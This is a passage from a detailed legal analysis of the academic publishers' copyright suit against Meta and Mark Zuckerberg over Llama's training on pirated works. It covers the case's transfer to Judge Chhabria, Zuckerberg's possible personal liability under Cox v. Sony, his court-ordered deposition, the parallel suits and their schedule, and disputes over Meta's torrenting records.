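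In response to the order, the authors in *Hobbs v. Meta*, a separate suit before Judge Engelmayer in New York, agreed on 2 October to move their case to California too. PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026) reports that they still thought there were strong reasons to stay but agreed "for reasons of efficiency". The parties also proposed to cancel the defendants' 7 October deadline for responding to the amended complaint and let the California court set a new one. The authors planned to ask that court to let their lawyers continue without local counsel, and Meta's side agreed not to oppose the request. The New York court entered an order on the agreement on 5 October and marked the case as transferred, according to PayAuthors' *Hobbs v. Meta is transferred out of New York* (2026).

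An earlier case against Meta had also moved from New York to the Northern District of California. A group of authors that included Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, filed it in October 2023 over the training of Llama, and it moved that December. On 5 July 2024 Chhabria consolidated it with *Kadrey*, as Akin's *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024) records. Huckabee and several others dropped their claims for good, and the remaining plaintiffs could not add substantive allegations to the complaint.

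The publishers have kept more independence than the Huckabee authors did, because Chhabria has not merged the publishers' suit with *Kadrey*. They keep their own complaint and their own arguments about market harm. At least one writer who had sued with Huckabee, Lysa TerKeurst, was among the thirteen authors who lost in June 2025.

### What the transfer changed

The transfer decided little beyond where the case will proceed. The publishers did not have to start again, and they keep their filing date of 5 May 2026, which matters because copyright claims have a three-year time limit. Castel's earlier rulings also carried over, so Saladin can still ask to intervene if the new judge considers certifying a class. Meta and Zuckerberg keep all their defences on the merits. The judge in the New Jersey case also left the defendants' arguments for dismissal to the court in California, as internetcases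 notes.

The transfer changed which appeals court's decisions bind the judge. When a case is transferred under section 1404(a) at a defendant's request, the new court normally applies the state law that the old court would have applied. On federal claims, however, the Ninth Circuit held in *Newton v. Thomason* (1994) that courts within its territory follow Ninth Circuit precedent, even if the case began elsewhere. All six of the publishers' counts are federal, so the Second Circuit's decisions, which would have bound Castel, are now only persuasive.

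The publishers lost some useful precedents when the case moved to California. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists was not fair use, partly because journal publishers lost licence fees that they had a working system for collecting. This is close to the argument about lost AI licences that Chhabria rejected as circular in *Kadrey*. In 2024, the Second Circuit also held that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books published by Hachette and others was not fair use.

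The plaintiffs might still have lost in New York. The Second Circuit has held that lost licence fees do not count against a defendant whose use is transformative, and in 2015 it found that Google's scanning of millions of books for a search engine was fair use. The Ninth Circuit also has a precedent that helps AI developers, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which it allowed a company to copy entire video games to learn how to make compatible ones.

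None of these decisions is about training a language model, and the Ninth Circuit may not rule on that soon. On 8 July Chhabria postponed the *Kadrey* authors' request to appeal because he preferred to send the question to the Ninth Circuit with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The publishers' suit could be one of those cases.

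## The claims against Zuckerberg personally

Zuckerberg is a defendant in five of the six counts, the four for direct infringement and Count V for contributory infringement. All five require proof that Meta infringed, so any fair use ruling in Meta's favour helps him too. By late October 2026, no court was reported to have ruled on whether he is personally liable. The question did not arise in *Kadrey*, where the authors sued only Meta.

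### What he allegedly knew and ordered

The publishers allege in the *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that Zuckerberg "personally authorized and actively encouraged" the infringement. Their evidence about particular decisions is weaker than this wording suggests.

| Date | What Zuckerberg allegedly did | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Pressed engineers who were short of training text | The words "demanded a solution", with no speaker named |
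| Early April 2023 | Told Meta to abandon licensing | Employees "escalated" the question to him; the licensing team then received verbal instructions to stop |
| By April 2023 | Approved torrenting from a pirate site | A New York employee's statement that the decision followed "a prior escalation to MZ" |
| Spring 2023 | Directed Meta to take books from LibGen and train on them | The same escalation |
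| Up to 2024 | Authorised, with other executives, the torrenting of over 267 terabytes | No document about his role |

The publishers also describe his general involvement in Meta's AI work. He chose Yann LeCun to lead it in 2013, recruited members of the Llama team himself and, according to Meta's president, recently moved his desk into the AI lab. This makes it more believable that he knew where the training data came from, but it is not evidence that he did.

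The April 2023 evidence matters most because it indicates that the choice between paying for books and pirating them reached Zuckerberg, but neither quotation records his answer. The publishers infer that he chose piracy because Meta then stopped seeking licences and went back to LibGen. The inference is natural, since an employee would be unlikely to mention an escalation to Zuckerberg if he had said no. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept reasonable inferences like this one, though a jury could reject it at trial.

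The timing is also a problem. In Count V, the publishers allege that employees took the question to Zuckerberg "[p]rior to torrenting", but by their own account Meta had already torrented LibGen in 2022, and then Books3. They offer no evidence connecting him to those downloads.

It is unclear whether Zuckerberg approved torrenting in 2023. The publishers say that Meta's engineers first tried to download LibGen directly from its website that spring, and switched to torrents because this was slow. James Beldock, whom Meta chose to testify for it about torrenting, was questioned on 28 August 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), an engineer directly downloaded about seven million LibGen files in 2023. Counts I and V cover only torrenting, so they fit Zuckerberg's conduct badly if he approved the use of LibGen and left the method to his engineers.

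Count III fits it better because that count covers training on the books, however Meta obtained them. But Meta has already succeeded once with a fair use defence of training.

The evidence that Zuckerberg knew the torrenting was infringement is even weaker. In Count V, the publishers base this allegation largely on his position as founder, chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. The worried messages they quote were between employees, and the publishers do not allege that Zuckerberg received any of them, or the December 2023 memo on the legal risks of using LibGen.

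Zuckerberg testified in *Kadrey* in December 2024 that he had not heard of LibGen, according to Meta's *Administrative Motion to Quash Apex Deposition* (2026). He also denied knowing that any employee had torrented training material or removed copyright management information. Meta summarized this testimony in its motion but did not attach the transcript.

Zuckerberg's denial is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the reference to an "escalation to MZ". An employee could have asked him whether to keep paying for licences without saying where the books would come from instead. A jury that believed this would probably clear him, but if it thought he was lying, it might treat the lie as further evidence that he knew the copying was wrong.

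Beldock's testimony leaves the matter open, since PayAuthors reports that Meta has no record of who approved LibGen. Neither side therefore has a document showing whether Zuckerberg or someone else approved it. On 19 October 2026, in *Kadrey* and four related suits, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to identify each person behind the decisions to acquire the LibGen and Anna's Archive collections and to use torrents, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta's answer could matter more to the claims against Zuckerberg than anything now in the complaint.

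### Liability for his own part in the copying

A company officer is personally liable for wrongs he authorises, directs or takes part in, even when he acts on the company's behalf. He is not liable for everything the company does simply because he runs it. The Ninth Circuit applied this general rule in a trademark case, *Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost* (1996), and courts apply the same idea to copyright. Zuckerberg could therefore be liable even if he did not download any books himself.

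In 2010 a federal judge in New York held Mark Gorton, the founder of LimeWire, personally liable along with his companies. Millions of people had used LimeWire, a file-sharing service, to swap pirated music. Gorton ran a small business that depended on file sharing, so it was easy to connect him with its main decisions. Meta has tens of thousands of employees, so Zuckerberg can more plausibly say that other people chose the datasets.

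The publishers call Zuckerberg the "guiding hand" behind Llama and "not a passive corporate officer, but a primary actor", partly to establish jurisdiction over him in New York. These descriptions won't prove the claim without evidence of specific orders. The order they describe most fully, to stop negotiating licences, was not itself unlawful. Meta was free to buy no books at all, so the order matters only because of what allegedly accompanied it.

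The direct claims vary in strength. The alleged instruction to train on LibGen supports Count III. Counts I and IV need evidence that Zuckerberg approved torrenting, and Count IV also concerns uploading. One employee warned that torrenting would mean sharing the files with outsiders, but the publishers do not say that anyone told Zuckerberg. Count II looks weakest, because the publishers do not describe any decision by him to use Common Crawl or the datasets made from it.

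He could also argue that approving a plan is not copying a book. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a direct infringer's own conduct must be the proximate cause of the copying. That case concerned an automated online service, and the publishers have a good reply in the rule that officers are liable for what they direct. If the argument succeeded, the publishers would have only Count V left against him.

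### Contributory infringement after Cox v. Sony

Before 2026, courts commonly held a person liable for contributory infringement if he knew about someone else's infringement and induced or materially contributed to it. Under that test, the publishers could have argued that Zuckerberg knew about the torrenting and supplied the staff, money and computers for it.

The Supreme Court ruled out most of that argument on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers sharing pirated music. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion, partly because Cox kept serving subscribers it knew to be repeat infringers. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that a provider is not liable merely for supplying a service it knows some customers will use to infringe. The provider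 must intend the infringement, as shown by inducing it or tailoring the service to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories, such as aiding and abetting.

The part of the decision about tailored services does not obviously apply to Zuckerberg, because he did not sell Meta a service. That leaves inducement, and the publishers drafted Count V accordingly. They allege that he encouraged Meta by "authorizing, approving, and/or directing" the torrenting, and one of the questions they propose for the whole class is whether he induced it.

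Those verbs describe different degrees of involvement. An order from Zuckerberg to torrent the books would be inducement on any sensible reading of *Cox*. Approving a proposal that could not go ahead without him probably would be too, since his approval would have started the infringement. If he found out about the torrenting and let it continue, that would look much more like what Cox did, and the publishers would probably lose.

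*Cox* therefore makes Count V less useful as a fallback. For both contributory and direct infringement, the publishers must now prove roughly the same thing, that Zuckerberg told Meta to make the copies or gave the necessary approval. Count V would still help them if the court ruled that only the people who physically made the copies can be direct infringers, but not much if they cannot show what Zuckerberg decided.

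Another court recently dismissed this kind of claim against Meta at an early stage. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a suit by the publishers of 243 songs, many recorded by Eminem, over copies in the music libraries of Meta's social media platforms. The judge let the direct infringement claim proceed but dismissed the claims for inducement, contributory infringement and vicarious infringement. But all the defendants were companies, so the judge did not have to decide whether a chief executive is liable when he allegedly orders his company to infringe.

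Chhabria may also have to apply *Cox* in *Kadrey*. The plaintiffs there now claim that Meta's torrenting was contributory as well as direct infringement, which Meta denies, according to *Kadrey v Meta Joint Case Managment* (2026), a joint filing of 25 June. Contributory infringement requires that someone else infringed, so that claim concerns Meta's dealings with outsiders rather than Zuckerberg's dealings with Meta. A ruling on it would still give the publishers a good idea of how strictly Chhabria reads *Cox*.

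### Vicarious liability

The publishers have not pleaded vicarious liability, although several of their allegations seem well suited to it. A person is vicariously liable if he has the right and ability to control the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim against the operator of a flea market where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The operator could have thrown the vendors out, and it earned admission and parking fees from the customers they attracted.

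This route is attractive to the publishers because it does not require proof that Zuckerberg knew about the infringement or ordered it. They could also easily show that he controls Meta.

The financial interest would be harder to prove. The publishers allege that Meta's share price has risen by almost 300% since it launched Llama, that this growth is "directly attributable" to its AI products and that Zuckerberg's fortune recently passed $200 billion. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and a share price can rise for many reasons. The publishers would have to trace some of the gain to the copying of books, not just to AI in general. They also could not rely only on the licence fees Meta saved. In *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a direct infringer's savings on licences do not by themselves give somebody else a direct financial benefit.

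*Cox* did not change the law on vicarious liability. The appeals court rejected the vicarious claim in 2024 because subscribers paid Cox the same fees whether or not they infringed, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling. The publishers could still ask Chhabria for permission to add a vicarious claim.

### His defence so far

There are no reports of Zuckerberg arguing in a filing in the publishers' suit that he is not personally liable, or of the publishers replying to such an argument. The best indication of what he will argue is Meta's August motion in other cases, in which Meta argued that he knew nothing about LibGen or torrenting and that employees with direct knowledge can explain what happened. That would be a defence to the claim that he authorised the copying, but not to a claim of vicarious liability, if the publishers added one.

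Authors have sued Zuckerberg over Llama in at least two other cases. Textbook authors did so in *Complaint Sullivan et al v Meta Platform* (2026), and another group of authors did so in *Hobbs et al v Platforms Inc et Complaint* (2026). The *Hobbs* plaintiffs also sued the AI researchers Guillaume Lample and Joelle Pineau, but dropped those claims on 9 September, according to PayAuthors' *Two individual defendants, Guillaume Lample and Joelle Pineau, are dismissed without prejudice* (2026). Because the dismissal was without prejudice, the plaintiffs may sue the two again. It is not a precedent for Zuckerberg, since the plaintiffs chose to drop the claims themselves.

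Suing Zuckerberg may not bring the publishers any more money. The Copyright Act allows one award of statutory damages per work against defendants who are jointly liable, so adding a second defendant does not double the total. Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, also lets a company cover an officer's liability if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving its interests. The advantages are more likely to be an injunction that binds him personally, easier access to his testimony and pressure to settle. Batliner suggests that the suit may be a sign that more copyright owners want to pursue individual officers.

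### The order to testify

In August 2026 a federal court in California ordered Zuckerberg to give a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, in four other copyright suits against Meta. The plaintiffs who sought it were:

- Entrepreneur Media, which sued in November 2025;
- Cambronne Inc. and its co-plaintiffs, who sued in December 2025;
- Chicken Soup for the Soul, which sued in March 2026;
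- Cognella, which sued on 4 May 2026, the day before the publishers.

Elsevier and its fellow plaintiffs had no part in the request. Their case was still in New York.

Meta opposed the deposition under the apex doctrine, which protects senior executives from harassment by people suing their companies. Courts applying it consider whether the executive has unique, firsthand knowledge of the facts, and whether the other side has first tried less intrusive ways of getting the information. Meta argued that the plaintiffs failed on both points. Zuckerberg had already testified for four and a half hours in *Kadrey*, and the plaintiffs had identified no new document that justified calling him back and still planned to question at least ten other witnesses. Meta was also preparing six people to testify for the company on more than forty topics.

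The plaintiffs wanted to question Zuckerberg about an opinion piece he had published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 July, the reorganisation of Meta's AI work in 2025, Meta's project to scan physical books, licensing, and whether the infringement was willful. Meta responded to each point in its motion, and some of its answers were reasonable. The article mentioned Meta only once, and Meta said a research director had named another employee with direct knowledge of the scanning project. Its argument on willfulness was less convincing. Meta said that the plaintiffs had cited nothing new about Zuckerberg since his first deposition, and it pointed to a case in which a judge had left similar questions to a company witness, but such a witness cannot easily say what Zuckerberg himself knew.

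Meta asked the court, if Zuckerberg had to testify, to wait until the other witnesses had finished, limit the session to two hours and generally bar questions about events before his first deposition. That last restriction would have kept the plaintiffs from asking about most of what he allegedly did in 2023.

The plaintiffs had reason to be confident because Chhabria had already said he thought they should have a chance to question Zuckerberg, though he let Meta object first, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should Mark Zuckerberg be deposed again in book author cases* (2026). He had also indicated that market dilution was not a suitable topic for the deposition. *Kadrey* offered a precedent too. Hixson (2024) allowed the first deposition there, citing evidence that Zuckerberg directly supervised Meta's AI products and was the main decision maker on releasing the language model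 openly. He did not require the authors to question other people first.

The court rejected Meta's motion on 11 August, according to Mealey's *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Cases* (2026). Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reports that the judge agreed with the plaintiffs that Zuckerberg has firsthand knowledge of company decisions about developing AI. It is not clear whether the court accepted any of the limits Meta proposed.

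A judge who orders a deposition decides only that the witness may know something useful and that questioning him is not too burdensome, so the order is not a finding that Zuckerberg did anything wrong. He is not a defendant in these four cases.

Before Meta filed its motion, the court told it to find a date for the deposition before 26 August. There is no public report that the deposition has taken place.

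### Whether the publishers can use his testimony

If Zuckerberg testifies, the publishers should be able to use what he says. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside the trial, but it does not block a party's own statements when an opponent offers them against him. Zuckerberg is a party to the publishers' suit, so this applies to his 2024 testimony as well as to any new deposition. The publishers could probably use the testimony against Meta too, because he testified, or would testify, as its chief executive about his work there.

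The full transcript may be harder to obtain than to get admitted, because companies often insist on confidentiality orders that restrict such material to the parties in one case. Chhabria's finding that the publishers' suit is related to *Kadrey* should make sharing easier to arrange, though it does not automatically open the files. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003) that it strongly favours giving people in related litigation access to existing evidence, so that they don't have to gather it again.

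The publishers can also seek to question Zuckerberg themselves. Meta could object that he has already testified, but the lawyers in the other four cases have little reason to ask about Elsevier's journal articles, and the publishers will want to know whether anyone mentioned those to him in April 2023. The apex doctrine, which limits depositions of senior executives, would be a weak defence because he is a defendant and the dispute is about what he personally decided.

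## The case before Judge Chhabria since October 2026

The publishers' suit arrived in California as case 4:26-cv-11415. The 4 stands for the court's Oakland division, and Chhabria sits in San Francisco, so the publishers had to ask for him. They filed the request in *Kadrey* on 14 October, because the district's rules send such motions to the judge with the oldest of the cases. They argued that both suits concern Meta's torrenting and its training of Llama on pirated books and articles. According to PayAuthors, Meta agreed that the cases were related. Meta had been trying since June to get the suit moved to this court.

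Chhabria granted the request on 22 October, three days after the deadline for responses. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026) explains that a related case ordinarily goes to the judge who has the earliest one. The suit appears to have gone to Chhabria, since Keller Rohrback lists it as 3:26-cv-11415-VC, which ends in his initials.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a case conference, schedule, motion to dismiss or ruling in the publishers' suit after that order. Keller Rohrback says the court has not set a trial date. The latest dated record from the Meta cases is an order of 28 October about three other suits. But court filings often go unreported for weeks, so Meta may already have responded to the complaint.

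### Related but separate

Under the district's Local Rule 3-12, two cases are related if they concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and if separate judges would probably duplicate a lot of work or reach conflicting results. The main effect is that one judge handles both.

PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports that, under the order of 28 October, the court will reschedule the case management conferences, at which the judge and lawyers plan the case. Anyone with a motion already set for a hearing must schedule a new hearing with Chhabria, and other case-management deadlines stay in force. The same terms probably apply to the publishers, since courts tend to use standard wording for these orders.

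Chhabria has consolidated three other authors' suits, including Huckabee's, merging them into *Kadrey*. He has only related the later suits by companies such as Entrepreneur Media, and the publishers' suit is also related but not consolidated.

The difference has already caused a dispute over how often Meta's employees must testify. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in *Kadrey* that June, the authors pointed out that the federal rules let the plaintiffs in each suit question a witness for seven hours. All the plaintiffs offered to share one seven-hour session, or nine hours if the *Kadrey* authors took part. Meta objected that the plan gave the plaintiffs more time with witnesses who spoke for the company than with those who testified personally. With four suits, Meta could have to provide 28 hours of testimony on the company's behalf. It wanted the plaintiffs to divide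 the normal time equally, and noted that 25 of its witnesses had already testified in *Kadrey*.

Meta will have an even stronger interest in limiting repeat testimony now that the publishers and several more authors are also before Chhabria. The publishers may not mind much if they get the evidence already gathered in return. On 22 May, Chhabria ordered that the *Kadrey* authors receive all the evidence gathered in the four company suits. A similar order for the publishers would save them a lot of time, but Meta would then argue that they needed little more evidence.

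### The other suits against Meta

Besides the publishers' suit, Chhabria has at least nine others over Llama.

| Suit | Plaintiffs | Proposed class action? | When it was filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kadrey* | Sarah Silverman and other authors | Yes | July 2023 |
| *Entrepreneur Media* | A magazine and book publisher | No | November 2025 |
| *Cambronne* | Cambronne Inc. and others | No | December 2025 |
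| *Chicken Soup for the Soul* | The company behind the book series | No | March 2026 |
| *Cognella* | An academic publisher | No | May 2026 |
| *Hobbs* | Authors who first sued in New York | Yes | May 2026 |
| *Sullivan* | Textbook authors | Yes | 2026 |
| *Older* | Individual author suit | No | October 2026 |
| *Sheard* | Individual author suit | No | October 2026 |

In the 28 October order, Judge Chhabria took on *Hobbs*, *Older* and *Sheard*. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria refuses to push back briefing on textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports that *Sullivan* was already before him.

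In June, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta parties submit case statement for remaining claims* (2026) counted 16 parallel cases against Meta, including a new one in South Carolina, *Das v. Meta*. Authors filed several more on 19 October, including *Older* and *Sheard*, but Chhabria's order did not cover three others, *Winspear*, *Reno* and *Levine*.

*Cognella* may be the most useful of these suits for the publishers to watch. Cognella sells to universities, as Cengage and McGraw Hill do, so its evidence of lost sales could be more like theirs than a novelist's would be. The four company suits are also well ahead because they already have a schedule.

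### The trial in May 2027 is not the publishers' trial

The schedule below covers *Kadrey* and the four company suits. The dates up to mid-February come from the June statement in *Kadrey*, and the later dates come from an October order described in PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2026 | Expert discovery closes |
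| 11 December 2026 | Plaintiffs file their first summary judgment brief |
| 11 January 2027 | Meta files its first brief |
| 29 January 2027 | Plaintiffs reply |
| 12 February 2027 | Meta replies |
| 25 February 2027 | Hearing on dispositive motions, which can end a claim without a trial |
| 20 April 2027 | Final conference before Entrepreneur Media's trial |
| 3 May 2027 | Entrepreneur Media's trial begins |

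Chhabria had set the trial for 24 May. He moved it forward to 3 May because Meta's lead trial lawyer also has to defend Amazon in a class action trial in Washington state that June. If that still leaves her too little time, she must ask the Washington court for a delay. If that court refuses, Chhabria wrote, "this case is going to trial on May 3."

If Entrepreneur Media settles, the next individual case takes its place, so Meta can't avoid a trial in May by settling with one plaintiff. This does not help the publishers get an earlier trial date, because their suit is a proposed class action.

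The publishers' case also came too late for this schedule. Chhabria related it to *Kadrey* only four weeks before expert discovery was due to close. Entrepreneur Media's suit will have taken about eighteen months to go from filing to trial. At the same pace, counted from October 2026, the publishers would reach trial in spring 2028, though a dispute over class certification could delay it.

The February hearing still matters a great deal to the publishers. *US judge may pause Meta torrenting case* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Chhabria was already keen in December 2025 to move Entrepreneur Media's case ahead of *Kadrey*. He was keen because the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had already lost on training, and a new plaintiff could offer the evidence of market harm that they had failed to provide. Meta (2026) said in a June filing that plaintiffs in the related cases were pursuing market dilution. Chhabria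 could therefore decide whether any of those plaintiffs has enough evidence of dilution before the publishers have to produce their own.

A ruling for Meta would not bind the publishers, because they are not parties to that case, but it would show them what evidence Chhabria considers inadequate. They could then hire different experts or collect different sales data. A final judgment against Meta could help them more directly. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a new plaintiff can hold a defendant to issues the defendant has already lost against someone else, if the trial judge considers this fair.

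It is uncertain how far this would go. A finding that Meta torrented a particular collection, or knew it was pirated, would be relevant to every suit, but harm from Llama to the market for business magazines would be weak evidence that it also harmed the market for cardiology journals.

### The uploading claim in Kadrey

At a November 2025 hearing, Chhabria told the *Kadrey* authors' lawyers he wanted to "make it very clear" that they had lost on training and that only the distribution claim remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors’ Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025). That claim closely resembles the publishers' Count IV.

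The authors say that Meta infringed by delivering pieces of their books to other torrent users and by making the books available to them. Courts disagree about whether offering a file counts as distribution without proof that anyone received it. Torrent logs may record how much data Meta uploaded but not which books it belonged to. If Chhabria accepts that making a book available is enough, the publishers could rely on lists of what was in the shared files, which would be far easier for a large class. If he requires proof of delivery, they may have to trace the uploads book by book.

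Meta also plans to argue that any uploading was fair use. The authors counter with Chhabria's 2022 decision about a subpoena to Twitter, in which he called it "obvious" that downloading and distributing music on peer-to-peer networks is not fair use. Meta can answer that people on those networks wanted free music, while it wanted training data and uploaded only because of how torrents work. That would extend Chhabria's 2025 reasoning that downloading for training shares the purpose of the training. But the argument seems harder for uploads, because the strangers who received the files were not training Llama.

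The authors have found better evidence since their 2025 defeat. They say that in early 2024 Meta asked an employee, Jelmer Van Der Linde, to torrent Anna's Archive. He refused, complaining to his manager that this "will mean seeding [uploading to others] while download is in progress" and was "not very legal". Another employee, Stephen Roller, had testified that he did not recall downloading LibGen, but Meta later disclosed that he had torrented at least 40 terabytes from it.

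Meta disputes the authors' account of these documents. But if Van Der Linde's message means what it appears to mean, at least one manager knew about the uploading before Meta torrented Anna's Archive. That would support the publishers' claim that the conduct alleged in Count IV was willful, at least for the 2024 downloads.

### The added contributory claim

The *Kadrey* authors have also added a claim for contributory infringement. At a hearing on 5 February 2026, Chhabria called their delay in raising it inexcusable. He still asked for more briefing on whether the claim would harm Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Can’t Close Door on Another Amended Complaint in AI Suit* (2026).

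Judge Chhabria allowed the claim on 25 March but spent much of the order criticizing the authors' lawyers, especially the firm Boies Schiller Flexner. Bloomberg Law's *Meta IP Judge Bashes Boies Schiller, But Lets Authors Amend Suit* (2026) quotes him as saying they seemed "so intent on bashing Meta" that they could not properly judge how to represent their clients. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Fourth Amended Complaint April 2026* (2026) says he put the absent class members first and found that adding the claim would not prejudice Meta, because related suits were continuing anyway.

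The authors' claim is that Meta helped other torrent users download the books, and that it helped LibGen and Anna's Archive by paying part of the cost of transferring their data. The second part takes up the possibility Chhabria mentioned in his 2025 footnote.

The Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* on the same day that Chhabria allowed the claim, and because of that decision the authors will probably need to show that Meta intended others to infringe. That is difficult if Meta only wanted the books for itself and tolerated the uploading. Paying towards a pirate site's costs looks more deliberate, but the authors would still have to prove that Meta did so to promote piracy and not just to get its own copies faster.

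The publishers accuse only Zuckerberg of contributory infringement, so a ruling on this claim will not decide any of their counts against Meta. But if the *Kadrey* authors survive summary judgment, the publishers could ask to add a similar claim against Meta. Chhabria's reasoning in March would help them, and they would be asking much earlier in their case than the authors did.

In the same order, Chhabria refused to let the authors gather evidence for class certification until their own claims survive summary judgment. On the present schedule, that can't happen before late February 2027. He could take the same approach with the publishers, who would then have to defeat Meta's fair use defence before they could make much progress towards class certification.

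### The refusal of an early appeal

On 8 June 2026, the *Kadrey* authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal immediately on one question, whether a company's download of a book from a shadow library can be fair use because the company later uses the book to train AI. They did not seek to appeal his finding that they lacked evidence of market dilution, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) explains.

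Federal law normally makes a losing party wait for a final judgment before appealing. To allow an earlier appeal, the judge must find that it involves a controlling question of law, that there are substantial grounds for disagreement about that question, and that an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. The appeals court must also agree to hear it. The authors argued that the question was new and that judges had already answered it differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They were referring to Alsup's *Bartz* ruling.

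Meta replied that the conflict with *Bartz* was "illusory". The authors had quoted Alsup's remark that pirating an available book is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", but left out his next sentence, in which he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis. Meta added that, unlike Anthropic, it had not built a permanent library. It also complained that the authors had waited nearly a year, and that the remaining claims would go ahead during the appeal anyway. (In July 2025, Meta itself had thought an early appeal made sense, provided that the rest of the case stopped in the meantime.)

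Meta was right about the quotation but exaggerated how well the two rulings fit together, since the judges had openly disagreed about piracy.

Chhabria refused the request on 8 July, preferring to wait because he expected a final judgment in one of the Meta cases before long. His short order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), was still partly sympathetic to the authors. He called the question "a difficult one" and wrote that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point".

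This is mildly encouraging for the publishers. In Count I, they treat the torrenting as an infringement in its own right, and they can now tell Chhabria that he has acknowledged the force of that argument. But he did not withdraw his 2025 holding, and he may have acknowledged the argument only to be polite while refusing the appeal.

The refusal also affects when they will get an appellate ruling. If Entrepreneur Media's case ends in a judgment in mid-2027, the Ninth Circuit might not rule until 2028 or later. Its decision would bind Chhabria in the publishers' suit if that were still pending. The publishers could therefore win before him and then lose the benefit because of the appeal in Entrepreneur Media's case, or lose before him and then be helped by that appeal.

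Meta also said in its filing that Chhabria had expressed doubts about certifying a class in *Kadrey*. According to Meta, he asked at the February hearing whether it might be better to wait for another class action over AI training. The publishers filed their class action three months later.

### Doubts about what Meta has disclosed

In September 2026, a federal judge in California questioned whether Meta had identified all the magazines it used for training. Meta had named only nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said the chance that it had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

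The remark was not a finding that Meta had hidden anything. A company that trained on a huge scrape of the web may honestly struggle to identify the magazines in it. But the publishers will face the same problem with journals, because they must show that Meta copied articles they own. A judge who doubts Meta's lists may order it to search the training data again, or to let the plaintiffs' experts search it. Either search would help most with Count II, where the articles are mixed with billions of web pages.

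The *Kadrey* authors have made similar complaints about torrenting. Fact discovery in their case closed in December 2024, but Meta kept finding more documents. In November 2025, Chhabria told the authors that their own side's conduct was mainly to blame for any gaps in the evidence. He still granted their request for more evidence that month, and a few days later Meta disclosed that another employee had torrented files from LibGen.

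On 25 June 2026, in the *Plaintiffs’ Administrative Motion for Leave* (2026), the authors asked to have Meta search the files of five more current or former workers and to question three of them. They said that documents produced since January showed a former AI director advising a colleague to conceal LibGen torrenting by renaming directories or files. They also said that Meta's logs accounted for only about 3.9 terabytes of the LibGen files that Guillaume Lample had torrented, although other evidence suggested he had torrented more.

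The public version of the motion is heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell how serious the alleged concealment was. Renaming a folder can be routine, but if the director meant to hide where the books came from, the message would be strong evidence of willfulness. On the training claim, it would help the publishers more than the *Kadrey* authors, who have already lost that claim.

The total of 267 terabytes in the publishers' complaint may be too low if Meta is still finding torrents years after the first lawsuit. More complete logs would help show how many of the files were duplicates.

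### The refusal of evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

The plaintiffs in *Cambronne*, *Chicken Soup for the Soul* and *Cognella* asked for documents and testimony from two of Meta's competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered how well the two companies' models write literary works, how the companies had tried to license books, and what torrent software and settings they had used.

Magistrate Judge Hixson refused all of it on 10 September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). He said the plaintiffs had not shown how other companies' models were connected to Meta's fair use defence. He also said that evidence about the licensing market was irrelevant under Chhabria's 2025 ruling, and that the plaintiffs' own expert could test how the torrent software worked.

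In opposing the request, OpenAI said its use of shadow libraries in training was very limited and happened years ago. Anthropic said it had used text from the pirated collections in *Bartz* only for early research models, not for any publicly released Claude model.

The decision on licensing is a bad sign for the publishers' argument about lost licence fees. Hixson applied Chhabria's rejection of that argument to plaintiffs who were not in *Kadrey*, even at the stage of gathering evidence. The publishers were not part of this dispute and can ask Chhabria to reconsider. They may point out that academic publishers have long collected photocopying fees through established licensing systems. So far, there is no sign that Chhabria has changed his mind.

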